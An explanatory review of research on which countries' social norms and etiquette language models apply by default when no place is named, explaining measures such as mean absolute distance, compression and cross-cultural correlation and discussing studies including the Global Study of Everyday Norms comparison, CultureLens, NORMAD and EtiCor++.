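# Which Places' Social Norms Do Language Models Treat as the Default?

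## What does it mean for a model to have a default place, and how is it tested?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about facts and also about manners, such as whether a message sounds rude or how late a guest may arrive. The right answer often depends on the place, but users usually don't mention one. Researchers have therefore begun to study which society's customs a model's answers follow when the user names no place, and how well the answers fit when the user names one.

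Whether a host should open a birthday present as soon as a guest hands it over can depend on the country. According to *Indonesian Culture*, a page in Cultural Atlas, an online reference work on national customs, gifts in Indonesia "are not opened immediately upon receiving them". In the same work's *American Culture*, Evason reports that people in the United States tend to open gifts while the giver is present, either at once or later along with other presents. UMBC's *Gratuity and Gift Giving*, a Maryland university's advice to international students, also says that the recipient usually opens the gift in front of the giver. The customs overlap a little, since an American host could set the present aside and open it an hour later with the giver watching. But a host in Jakarta who opened it at the door on a chatbot's advice would go against the custom recorded for Indonesia.

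In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) turned this case into a test item in which a model chooses between a host who opens the gift right away and one who sets it aside for later. They treated the Indonesian entry as a documented norm, which is a norm that a reference source records for a country and that counts as the right answer in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). In some prompts (the text that a user or researcher gives a model), they stated the opposite, that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, to see whether the model would accept it. Such a false statement about a country's norm is called a contradictory norm.

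### Norms, manners and laws

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares a system of norms to a grammar, which specifies what is acceptable although nobody designed it. Many norms, like many rules of grammar, go unstated. The same encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Few people could put this norm into words, but most notice when a stranger breaks it.

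Etiquette covers the social norms of manners, such as those for eating, visiting, greeting and giving gifts. *EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) defines it more loosely, as the norms, conventions or rules for how to behave in a particular social situation, and includes business meetings and travel. Politeness is behaviour that draws on such norms. *Politeness in Pragmatics* (Kádár, 2017) defines it as behaviour, verbal or otherwise, through which people indicate that they take into account others' feelings about how they should be treated. Whether an act is polite depends on how the people involved judge it. If a host leaves a guest's present unopened, the guest may find this tactful or cold, depending on what they expected.

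Appropriateness is broader than any of these. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use the word for whatever guides individual action by prescribing or ruling out conduct, dress and speech. It varies with company and role as well as with country. People act differently with friends than in the office, and two friends may take turns paying for dinner without any society-wide rule that they should. Leibo and colleagues reserve "norm" for what governs dealings among strangers, where the wider group's approval and disapproval sustain a pattern of behaviour. This is the part of appropriateness that a survey can capture by asking many people in a country how appropriate it is to laugh on a bus.

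Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people commonly approve of. *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* traces this distinction to Cialdini and colleagues. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people consider noble but far fewer sign up for. People can also misjudge what others approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A common habit also doesn't have to be a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and they would continue even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

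A test of norms has to settle whether it scores what people approve of or what they commonly do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) collected separate ratings of how appropriate and how common a behaviour was in a survey of 90 societies. Reference works distinguish the two less carefully. The line about Indonesian gifts describes what people do, but it appears in a list of etiquette, and Arif and colleagues reasonably interpret it as a rule, using it to mark an answer about what the host *should* do. The measures described below all concern approval.

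Laws also need to be distinguished from norms. Eriksson and colleagues treat norms as informal rules distinct from formal law, whereas Leibo and colleagues count laws among the explicit norms, meaning those that people can state as rules. The narrower usage works better for questions of manners, because much of the pressure to comply is informal. For example, American restaurants do not add a tip to the bill for a small party, as UMBC tells its students, but the waiter still expects one. Some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, are both laws and informal norms.

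Broad values, such as the weight a society gives to personal freedom or purity, are more general than norms. They help to explain norms but don't determine them in any simple way. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, societies whose morality centred more on protecting individuals were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people found vulgar, but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences for others in a particular situation. A researcher therefore cannot infer a country's norms, such as its table manners, directly from its score on a values survey.

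### Profiles, training and countries

A model's profile is its set of judgments on a fixed list of scenarios. The default profile comes from prompts that name no place. A place-conditioned profile comes from prompts that tell the model which country or society to judge for, and a researcher can collect one for each country on a list. A default in this sense is a pattern in the answers, whether or not the model stores a location or infers where the user lives. A prompt that names no place may still hint at one through its language, spelling or currency.

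Locale-conditional norm-following means changing a judgment or advice according to the place the user is in, comes from or asks about. These places may all be different, as when an Indonesian living in Toronto wants advice about a dinner in Osaka.

A model's default may come partly from either of two phases of training. In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Leibo and colleagues describe this as learning to imitate human language at scale. The model also absorbs customs that the writers described or took for granted. In post-training, which follows, developers use example answers, human or AI ratings and written principles to shape how the model responds. The people who write the examples or give the ratings may rely on their own sense of good manners.

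Culture has too many aspects to measure directly, so researchers study it through stand-ins. Dwivedi and colleagues, for example, study etiquette. Researchers usually divide cultures by country, mostly for practical reasons. Surveys commonly report results by country, reference works organize their entries by country, and a prompt can name a country in a word or two. Some researchers also group countries into larger regions. Dwivedi and colleagues use five, one of which includes Russia, Australia and the United States. Others single out the Anglophone countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). All of these divisions are rough because customs also vary within a country and from person to person, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge about their own records.

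### Three different claims about a default

Someone who complains that a model "defaults to America" may mean that its default profile resembles the American one, that it is more accurate about the United States than about other places, or that its wrong answers about other places tend to be American answers. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A model's default place, the place it is most accurate about, and the place its errors lean toward can differ. Suppose a model reproduced survey averages perfectly whenever the prompt named a country, and gave American ratings whenever it did not. Its default would resemble the United States, but it would be equally accurate about every country and have no errors to lean in any direction. Another model might be most accurate about Japan, because many guidebooks explain Japanese etiquette at length, and still advise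 every host to open the present at once when the prompt names no place. A third might attribute every unfamiliar custom to the Middle East while its own advice followed Canadian customs.

If a model's only fault is that its default answers resemble one place's norms, a user can correct this by naming their country. But if the model is more accurate about some countries than others, naming the country still leaves some users with worse answers. Those users may not find out, because the answers now appear to take their country into account.

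### The measures

**Resemblance.** To compare two profiles, a researcher takes the difference between their ratings of each scenario, ignores the sign, and averages. For profiles $P$ and $Q$ over $n$ scenarios, the mean absolute distance is

$$d(P,Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\lvert P_s-Q_s\rvert$$

where $P_s$ and $Q_s$ are the two ratings of scenario $s$. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, apply this to ratings from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), so two profiles can be at most 5 points apart. The default resembles whichever place has the profile at the smallest distance from it.

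Researchers can compare a model's default profile with either the model's own place-conditioned profiles or the survey profiles, which record what people in each place answered. A default can be close to the model's estimates for Americans without being close to what Americans answered. Eriksson and colleagues compute both distances, and readers should check which one any claim about a default is based on.

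A small distance between a model's ratings and a country's can also be a coincidence. If a country's ratings fall in the middle of the range on most scenarios, a model that gives middling ratings will be close to that country whatever the source of its answers. Researchers can check for this by measuring each country's distance from the average of the others and seeing whether the model's nearest match is simply the most typical country.

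Where no survey exists, researchers can use documented norms instead. They leave the country out of the prompt, collect the model's choices, and count how often those choices match each country's documented norms. Only items on which countries differ help identify a default. Advice to thank the giver would match the documented norm almost everywhere, while advice to open the gift immediately matches the American norm and contradicts the Indonesian one.

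**Accuracy for each place.** The same distance formula compares the model's profile for a place with the survey profile for that place, giving the mean absolute error for the society. Part of this error may come from a general tendency to rate everything too strictly or too leniently. The level offset measures that tendency as the average signed difference between estimate and survey. Eriksson and colleagues subtract each society's offset before comparing errors between societies, so that a model's general strictness does not count as inaccuracy about the most permissive places.

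A model can have low error within each society even if it has no information about how societies differ. Nearly everywhere, people accept laughter at a party more readily than at a funeral, and a model that reproduces that shared pattern will score fairly well for any country. Two further measures address the differences by looking across societies, one scenario at a time.

Write $E_c$ for the model's estimate for society $c$ on a given scenario and $M_c$ for the survey average there. Compression is the spread of the estimates divided by the spread of the survey averages:

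$$\text{compression}=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(E_c)}{\mathrm{SD}(M_c)}$$

SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean. A value below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike, and a value above 1 means it exaggerates their differences.

Cross-cultural accuracy is the correlation between the same two sets of numbers. With $\bar{E}$ and $\bar{M}$ for their means across societies,

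$$r=\frac{\sum_c (E_c-\bar{E})(M_c-\bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (E_c-\bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (M_c-\bar{M})^2}}$$

The correlation equals 1 when the estimates rise in a perfect straight line with the survey averages, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and -1 when the estimates fall in a perfect straight line as the averages rise. Eriksson and colleagues compute both figures for each scenario and then average over scenarios. Neither figure determines the other. Halving every difference between societies in the estimates lowers compression without changing the correlation, while shuffling the estimates among the societies can lower the correlation without changing compression. If a model gives every society the same rating, compression is 0 and the correlation is undefined. Because survey averages come from samples of people, chance variation would keep even a perfect set of estimates from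 correlating at exactly 1.

**The direction of errors.** Dwivedi and colleagues approach this with a different task. They show a model a statement of etiquette and ask which region it comes from. Their Bias For Region Score is the share of items from elsewhere that the model assigns to region $R$:

$$\mathrm{BFS}(R)=\frac{\text{items from outside } R \text{ that the model assigns to } R}{\text{all items from outside } R}$$

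If 800 items come from outside $R$ and the model places 200 of them in $R$, the score is 0.25. The denominator counts every item from outside $R$, including those the model gets right, so the score rises with the model's general error rate. A model that made no mistakes would score 0 for every region, and one that guessed blindly among five regions would score about 0.2 for each. Dwivedi and colleagues present the score as showing which region a model prefers when it is wrong, but it is evidence of such a preference only when one region's score is well above the others.

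The Preference Score is the share of all items that the model assigns to $R$, which Dwivedi and colleagues compare with $R$'s true share of the collection. Guessing can distort this comparison. The Indian subcontinent supplies about 9% of their items, so a model guessing at random would assign it 20% and appear to favour it by 11 percentage points. The pairwise score is the fraction of one region's misplaced items that the model assigns to a particular other region, for instance how often it assigns a misplaced Latin American custom to North America and Europe.

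This kind of lean is open to interpretation. A model that assigns many foreign customs to one region could be treating that region's manners as normal, or it could equally be treating the region as the home of anything that sounds unusual, which is nearly the opposite. The task measures how a model attributes customs. Finding out what the model would advise a host to do requires a separate test.

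### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, people in three places rate how acceptable a behaviour is in one scenario, on a scale from -2.5 to +2.5. People in place A find it very acceptable, people in B are indifferent, and people in C find it very unacceptable.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | +2 | 0 | -2 |
| First model's estimate | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Second model's estimate | 0 | +1 | -1 |

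Both models have a compression of 0.5, meaning that their estimates vary half as much between places as the survey averages do. The survey averages have a standard deviation of about 1.63. Each model's estimates are +1, 0 and -1 in some order, so their standard deviation is about 0.82.

The correlations differ. All the means are 0, so the top of the formula is the sum of each estimate multiplied by its survey average. For the first model, the top is $2+0+2=4$ and the bottom is $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{8}=4$, so the correlation is 1. For the second, the top is $0+0+2=2$ and the bottom is again 4, so the correlation is 0.5. The first model puts the places in the right order and at the right relative distances. The second puts B above A, so a traveller who relied on it would expect the warmest reception in B instead of A.

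If the first model were more severe, with each estimate 1 point lower, its estimates would be 0, -1 and -2. Compression and correlation would stay the same, but the error would now be 2 points for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Someone looking only at the errors would conclude that the model had excellent information about C and poor information about A, although the only change was a uniform shift. Researchers can't distinguish that shift from ignorance of A with a single scenario, which is one reason they use many.

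In the original estimates, the first model places A too low and C too high, so both errors are towards B. Any model that understates differences will pull the extremes towards the middle, where B is, so these errors don't by themselves show a bias towards B.

Finally, let the first model, with its original estimates, rate the behaviour when the prompt names no place. Suppose it answers +0.9.

| Distance from the default answer of +0.9 | A | B | C |
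|---|---|---|---|
| To the model's own estimate for the place | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| To the survey average for the place | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The default is nearly identical to the model's own estimate for A, but it is closer to the survey value for B than to the one for A. Compression causes this difference. The model's estimate for A is +1 instead of the survey value of +2, which places it exactly halfway between the survey values for A and B. The default is 0.1 below that estimate, so it is slightly closer to B. A researcher who reported only the distance of 0.1 could truthfully write that the model's default place is A, and a reader in A could wrongly take this to mean that the default answer matches what people there think.

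## Whose norms does a model apply when no place is named?

Real models behave much like the invented one. In September 2026, as part of a larger comparison between models and people, Eriksson and colleagues showed that four commercial models give ratings close to their United States ratings when a prompt names no place. Yet those ratings aren't especially close to the ones people in the United States gave in a survey.

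### The model's picture of America

The human data in that comparison come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, for which Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. The survey combines 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, eating, arguing, crying and kissing, with 10 situations, such as a party, a restaurant and a public park, to make 150 scenarios. Each society's average for a scenario is typically based on 54 ratings. The samples are not nationally representative, since about 70% of respondents were students and the mean age was 28. However, they do preserve many differences between societies. Three of the survey's value measures, including belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with the same measures in representative surveys.

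The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The main prompt told the model to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to reply only with an estimate of their average rating. Eriksson and colleagues asked five times for every society and scenario, which took more than 67,000 requests per model, and averaged the replies. They then ran the 150 scenarios again without naming a society, also five times each, and those answers form the default profile. Its mean absolute distance from the same model's profiles of the named societies was as follows, in points on the scale from -2.5 to +2.5.

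| Model | Closest named society | Distance to the model's United States profile | Distance to the mean of its 90 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia (0.16) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for Claude Opus 4.6, where Australia was closer by a hundredth of a point. That difference is too small to mean much. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

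All of these distances are small for a scale 5 points wide, because the models give different societies similar profiles. It is more useful to compare them with the distance between a model's profile for a single named society and the mean of all its profiles, which averages 0.19 to 0.23 points. Gemini's default is about as far from the mean as a typical country's profile is, but only half as far from the United States profile. GPT-5.4's default is further from the mean than a typical country's profile is, and its closest match is still 0.20 points away, so part of what distinguishes it from the mean doesn't match any society on the list.

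The match wasn't due to American ratings being close to average. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked each model's 90 profiles from most to least typical, the United States came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model. If the default were simply close to average, it would have matched dozens of other societies better.

The result changes when each model's default is compared with people's actual survey answers instead of the model's own estimates of them. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 surveyed societies by how close their answers were to each model's default, closest first, and the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. GPT-5's default is 0.11 points from its estimates for Americans, but it is probably several times as far from Americans' actual answers, because GPT-5 missed the survey averages by 0.87 points on average even when the prompt named the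 society.

Some of this mismatch may have little to do with culture. With a society named, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, and exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. If the default ratings share these tendencies, they will be closer to those of strict societies with sharp contrasts, regardless of where the model's norms came from. The American respondents were also a convenience sample, and a representative one might rank differently, but neither this nor the models' tendencies would make the default ratings an accurate measure of American opinion.

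By default, a model therefore applies its own estimate of American norms. Someone in Ohio who asks whether it is all right to argue in a restaurant, without saying where, gets roughly the answer the model would give if asked what Americans think. Other Americans may not agree with that answer. Someone in Nairobi gets the same answer, which has the further problem of not being about Kenya. These rankings give only weak evidence that the default serves Americans well, although the phrase "American bias" suggests that it does.

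The test was exploratory, because neither of the two predictions Eriksson and colleagues registered before querying the last three models concerned the default. But models from three companies gave nearly the same result, which makes a chance finding unlikely.

Studies of broad values found a similar pattern. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that five earlier models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown gave a questionnaire on cultural values to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that most came closest to the United States when the prompt specified no culture. These results are only supporting evidence, because broad values don't determine specific norms such as table manners.

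### Advice in the model's own words

Users usually describe a situation and ask what to do, rather than ask for a number between -2.5 and +2.5. Arif and colleagues tested this kind of question in October 2026 with a benchmark called CultureLens. They built its 9,261 scenarios, which cover 75 countries, from the national profiles in Cultural Atlas.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped generate the scenarios in four stages. It first broke each section of a country's profile into single norms. For each norm, it then wrote a situation and a question that don't mention the country, and separate sentences stating the country, the true norm and a contradictory norm. Next it wrote two possible answers, one fitting the true norm and the other fitting the contradictory one. Finally, it matched the true norm with up to three general values, such as humility or tradition, and wrote a sentence expressing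 them. Some norms matched no value, so only 3,495 scenarios have this sentence. Three people checked 200 of the scenarios between them and rated how well each reflected its norm, with an average score of 4.79 out of 5.

In one scenario, from the profile of Thailand, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The documented norm is to avoid criticising others directly, so the right answer is to point out the errors indirectly. The matching value sentence is about the importance of not harming or offending others. Because these pieces are separate, the researchers could add them to the prompt in different combinations, which gave eight conditions.

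| Condition | Country | Value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | – | – | – |
| Country only | stated | – | – |
| Value only | – | stated | – |
| Norm only | – | – | true |
| Country and value | stated | stated | – |
| Country and norm | stated | – | true |
| Country, value and norm | stated | stated | true |
| Country and contradictory norm | stated | – | false |

The first two conditions matter most for identifying the default norms. The "no evidence" prompt includes only the colleague, the flawed plan and the question. The "country only" prompt adds that the scene takes place in Thailand.

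Arif and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B. The models chose between the two prepared answers in one version of the test and wrote their own advice in the other. Two other language models, given the country and the documented norm but not the condition, labelled each piece of advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm. Human annotators labelled a sample and agreed with those labels about 86% of the time on whether an answer was aligned.

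When the prompt gave no evidence of the country, the models' advice matched the documented norm in 64% to 74% of scenarios from the five Anglophone countries, but in only 38% to 50% of those from the other 70. The gap was 21.8 percentage points for Llama, 23.6 for Qwen and 26.3 for Gemma. Naming the country reduced it to between 6.9 and 8.7 points, because results for the other countries improved by 15.6 to 24.4 points while the Anglophone results rose by only 2.5 to 7.2.

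Each CultureLens scenario belongs to one country, whereas Eriksson and colleagues used the same 150 scenarios for every society. The models could therefore have fit the Anglophone profiles more often because those profiles contained more norms that hold almost everywhere. But easier scenarios should stay easier when the prompt names the country, and naming it removed most of the gap. Easier scenarios, or better knowledge of Anglophone countries, could account for the 7 to 9 points that remained, though they are a poor explanation for the part that disappeared.

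The gap was also much smaller when the models chose between two prepared answers. With no evidence, it was 7.9 points for Llama and 11.2 for Qwen, and slightly reversed for Gemma, at -1.4. One likely reason is that the options themselves hinted at the answer. Without knowing the country, the models still picked the documented behaviour 70% to 78% of the time, so one option must have looked better on general grounds in many scenarios. A model can pick tactful feedback over blunt feedback when offered both and still recommend blunt feedback when it writes the advice itself. A multiple-choice test would have missed most of this default in Llama and Qwen, and all of it in Gemma.

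Arif and colleagues also read 45 of the misaligned answers for countries outside the Anglophone group, and all but one recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with the documented norm. The advice was to use a colleague's first name, fill a silence in a meeting, and give every opinion equal weight whatever the speaker's age. According to these answers, men should extend a hand first, and a fifteen-minute delay is unprofessional. These are the manners of a punctual, informal office. Other answers were only partially aligned, usually because they left out the documented behaviour or offered it as one option among several. These made up between 17% and 27% of all the answers under "no evidence".

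Telling the model which value mattered in the situation, without naming the country, did little to shift the default. The gap between Anglophone and other countries was still 20.0 to 21.8 points. A prompt that says avoiding offence is important doesn't specify what would cause offence.

### What changes inside the model

Arif and colleagues then looked for the default in the models' internal states. As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, which the model uses to produce its answer. They compared the lists produced when the prompt named the country with those produced when it didn't.

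1. They gave the model a scenario with no country and recorded the list of numbers at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. They used one layer around the middle of each model.
2. They gave it the same scenario with the country named and recorded the list again.
3. They measured how far the second list lay from the first, as a fraction of the first list's length.
4. They averaged this figure over all of the country's scenarios.

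Treating each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, the shift for one scenario is

$$\sigma=\frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}}-h_{\text{none}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}}\rVert}$$

where $h_{\text{none}}$ is the state without the country, $h_{\text{country}}$ is the state with it, and the double bars stand for length. A shift of 0.4 means that naming the country moved the state by 40% of its original length. The reasoning behind the measure is that naming a country should change little if the model was already assuming something like it.

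Naming the United States moved the model's state less than naming any of the other 74 countries, in all three models. Its shift was about half the average for non-Anglophone countries in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters in Qwen. Canada and the United Kingdom had shifts among the four smallest in every model. The other Anglophone countries were less consistent. Australia and New Zealand had the 4th and 5th smallest shifts in Llama, but the 10th and 31st smallest in Gemma. "Anglophone default" is therefore a loose name for a default centred on the United States, with Canada and the United Kingdom nearby.

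A very common country name might shift a model's state less than a rare one, regardless of the country's norms. Arif and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. The further a country's name shifted the state, the more naming that country improved the alignment of the model's answers, with rank correlations across countries of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen. The five Anglophone countries did not create this relation, which weakened only a little when they were left out, to 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59.

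The evidence is still indirect. As Arif and colleagues point out, it is correlational and comes from one position in the prompt. They also named each country only in its own scenarios, so the American figure comes from American situations and the Thai figure from Thai ones. A more direct test would take the Thai scenario about the flawed plan, name Thailand in one prompt and the United States in another, and compare how far each moves the state. If the model assumes America by default, naming the United States should move the state less, even though the scenario is Thai.

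The internal measurements make it less likely that the survey result came only from asking for numerical ratings, because small open models writing advice had much the same default as large commercial models giving ratings. However, both studies tested this default in English. Eriksson and colleagues used other languages only in prompts that named a society, so the default they found may not hold for a user who writes in another language, such as Korean.

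### Metaphors that lean less consistently

Other research complicates the idea of a single American default. *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) asked one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the concepts of time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompts either asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 600 metaphors, all in English.

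The researchers used a second model to turn each metaphor into a list of 3,072 numbers, with sentences of similar meaning getting similar lists. For each concept, they averaged the 20 lists from each condition and checked whether the default average was closer to the American average or to another country's. With five concepts and four other countries, they made 20 comparisons.

| Concept | Default significantly closer to the United States than to | Default significantly closer than to the United States to |
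|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Six comparisons favoured the United States, two favoured another country, and twelve showed no significant difference. The three results for success and freedom were significant only at the 5% level, the weakest threshold, and one or two such results in 20 comparisons could easily be due to chance. The results for time and death are more reliable.

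Even these may partly reflect how the model handled the other countries. Of its 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 used a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it, and most of the Chinese ones used a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Chang and colleagues describe the default metaphors as poetic but not tied to any one culture's symbols. A varied set of metaphors without local imagery will be far from a set that repeats one local image, so the default could look American because the American metaphors were less stereotyped. The study also compares concepts rather than rules of conduct. It can show that a default may vary from topic to topic, but it gives little evidence of which norms a model would apply to conduct, such as whether a guest should arrive on time.

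Japan stands out in these results. For none of the five concepts was the default significantly closer to the United States than to Japan.

### Choosing a country to talk about

Japan stands out far more in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* by Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026). They wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as what traditional dances exist or what role neighbours play, and translated them into 24 languages. No question named a place, and the prompt told the model to choose one itself and be brief. Eight models answered, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model then listed up to five countries that each answer referred to.

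On average, two thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Answers to questions in German, for example, mostly referred to Germany. The share was lowest for English, at 31%. The 10,560 answers to the English questions mentioned Japan most often (2,893 times), followed by the United States (2,028), India (695) and China (367).

When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues left out each language's own countries, Japan was mentioned about 13,300 times across all the languages and the United States about 9,500 times. This comparison is a little unfair to the United States, which loses its English total, while Japan loses only its Japanese one. Among the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan led in eleven, including Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, and the United States led in the other eleven, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili. Five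 models mentioned Japan more often, GPT-4o mini and Command R mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini mentioned each exactly 1,493 times.

The rankings also varied by topic. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth on politics and history. Both countries still appeared far more often than nearly all others, even though Japan has less than 2% of the world's population. If "default" meant the foreign country a model most readily brings up, Japan would qualify at least as well as the United States.

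But choosing a country to talk about is a different task from choosing whose norm to apply. A well-read American asked to describe the table manners of a country of their choice might pick Japan, because there is a lot to explain and many books explain it. If a friend asks whether to start eating before the host does, the same person answers from habit and mentions no country. The counts don't rule out that a model does the same, with Japan as its usual example and American manners as its unstated standard.

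The studies' prompts encourage different results. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues told the models to pick a place, which invites an interesting example. The "no evidence" condition of CultureLens gave the models a practical problem to solve and no reason to consider places. CultureLens would classify advice that follows American office manners without saying so as misaligned with the Thai norm, while the Japanese-culture study would probably count it as an answer with no identifiable country.

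Most of the 1,320 questions also aren't about conduct. They cover topics such as rivers, film industries, commodity markets and historical tours. Manners and etiquette is one of 66 subtopics and has 20 questions. A user can't learn from an answer about Japanese dance how the model would judge someone who arrives late. The counts are better evidence of which cultures people hear about when they ask a model for examples. The concentration on a few countries is a separate problem there, because someone who asks for wedding customs from anywhere in the world is likely to get Japanese ones again, however well the model could describe Samoan ones.

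## How well do models judge etiquette once the place is named?

Naming the country corrects an American default only if the model can then judge by that country's norms. Researchers have been testing this since 2023. The early tests used models that are now several generations old, but later studies reuse the same questions. Some of the best-known figures are also easy to misread.

### A clean plate in Egypt

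*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, covering eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners. GPT-4 wrote the stories from norms in Cultural Atlas. No story mentions its country, and each ends by asking whether a character's action is acceptable. The right answer is "yes" if the character follows the norm, "no" if the character breaks it, and "neutral" if the story doesn't involve the norm.

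In one story for Egypt, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house. He empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The right answer is "no", because the documented norm is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. The model sees the story with one of three kinds of help:

1. The country alone. The model has to know the Egyptian custom and apply it.
2. The country and a general value, here respect and appreciation for the host's effort. This doesn't settle the matter, since Michael cleaned his plate for exactly that reason.
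3. The rule itself, that it is correct to leave a small amount of food. Knowledge of Egypt is no longer necessary. The model only has to notice that an empty plate breaks the rule.

The characters' names may also mislead a model. Rao and colleagues kept place names out of the stories, but a dinner with Michael and Tom seems more likely to take place in Leeds than in Cairo.

| Help given | Best models | People |
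|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Rule | GPT-4 87.6%, Mistral-7B 81.8%, Llama-2-70B 71.3% | 95.6% |

Guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so the models had only a little information about the countries. According to the paper's abstract, the best models score below 82% even with the rule, but this is true only if GPT-4 is excluded. There is a case for excluding it, because GPT-4 wrote the stories, which may have made them easier for it.

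The human scores come from small groups. Two graduate students judged 480 stories when given the rule. When given the country and value, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, 36 in all. The human score of about 92% is therefore for people judging the place they come from, and nobody knows what one person would score on 75 countries. That score is still a reasonable standard for a product used by people in all those countries, and a small sample can't explain a gap of nearly 30 points.

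Part of the gap has little to do with etiquette. On the "neutral" stories, five of the better models averaged only 42% even when they had the rule, while people scored 98%. In one story for Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is that it's okay to compliment the food whatever one thinks of it. The expected answer is "neutral", because sharing lunch has nothing to do with compliments. A model that answers "yes" is wrong on the test, but it hasn't misjudged Mexican manners. Rao and colleagues blame overconfidence and a tendency to agree. The second explanation fits their finding that models did better on stories where the character follows the norm than on those where the character breaks it.

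Of the four topics, the models did worst on gifts. Gift norms can specify the number, colour and wrapping, which a model can't work out from general politeness.

The better models were also more uneven across countries. When given the country and the value, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the group Rao and colleagues call African-Islamic, which includes Saudi Arabia. So did a version of Llama-1-30B with extra training on people's preferences between answers. Without that training, the same model did poorly everywhere, as did the smaller Llama-2-13B. Improvements in size and training therefore raised scores more for English-speaking countries than for the African-Islamic group. As the CultureLens results showed, newer models still had a gap of this kind in 2026.

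### Guessing where a custom comes from

A second line of work began with EtiCor, a 2023 collection of about 35,000 statements about etiquette. Dwivedi and colleagues cleaned the collection and used government pages, travel sites and similar sources to expand it into EtiCor++, which has 47,720 statements. They then gave five models the region-guessing task described earlier. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on 200 statements from each region, and ran the experiment three times on the three smaller models.

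The middle column of the table below shows the region each model over-chose most and the percentage-point difference between that region's share of the model's answers and its share of the statements. The last column shows where the largest share of the model's wrong guesses went.

| Model | Most over-chosen region | Where most wrong guesses went |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | North America and Europe (+10.6) | North America and Europe (38.1%) |
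| Gemini 1.5 | North America and Europe (+28.1) | North America and Europe (65.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 | East Asia (+10.0) | East Asia (35.6%) |
| Gemma 2 | Indian subcontinent (+17.7) | Indian subcontinent (47.2%) |
| Phi-3.5 | Indian subcontinent (+11.1) | North America and Europe (57.3%) |

Gemini leaned strongly towards the West, while Llama and Gemma leaned elsewhere. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western regions and treat Llama and Gemma as rare exceptions, but two models out of five are not rare exceptions. Phi's result is mixed. Its wrong guesses went mainly to North America and Europe, and its apparent preference for the Indian subcontinent is no larger than blind guessing would produce. North America and Europe came first or second among the wrong guesses of every model, including Llama and Gemma.

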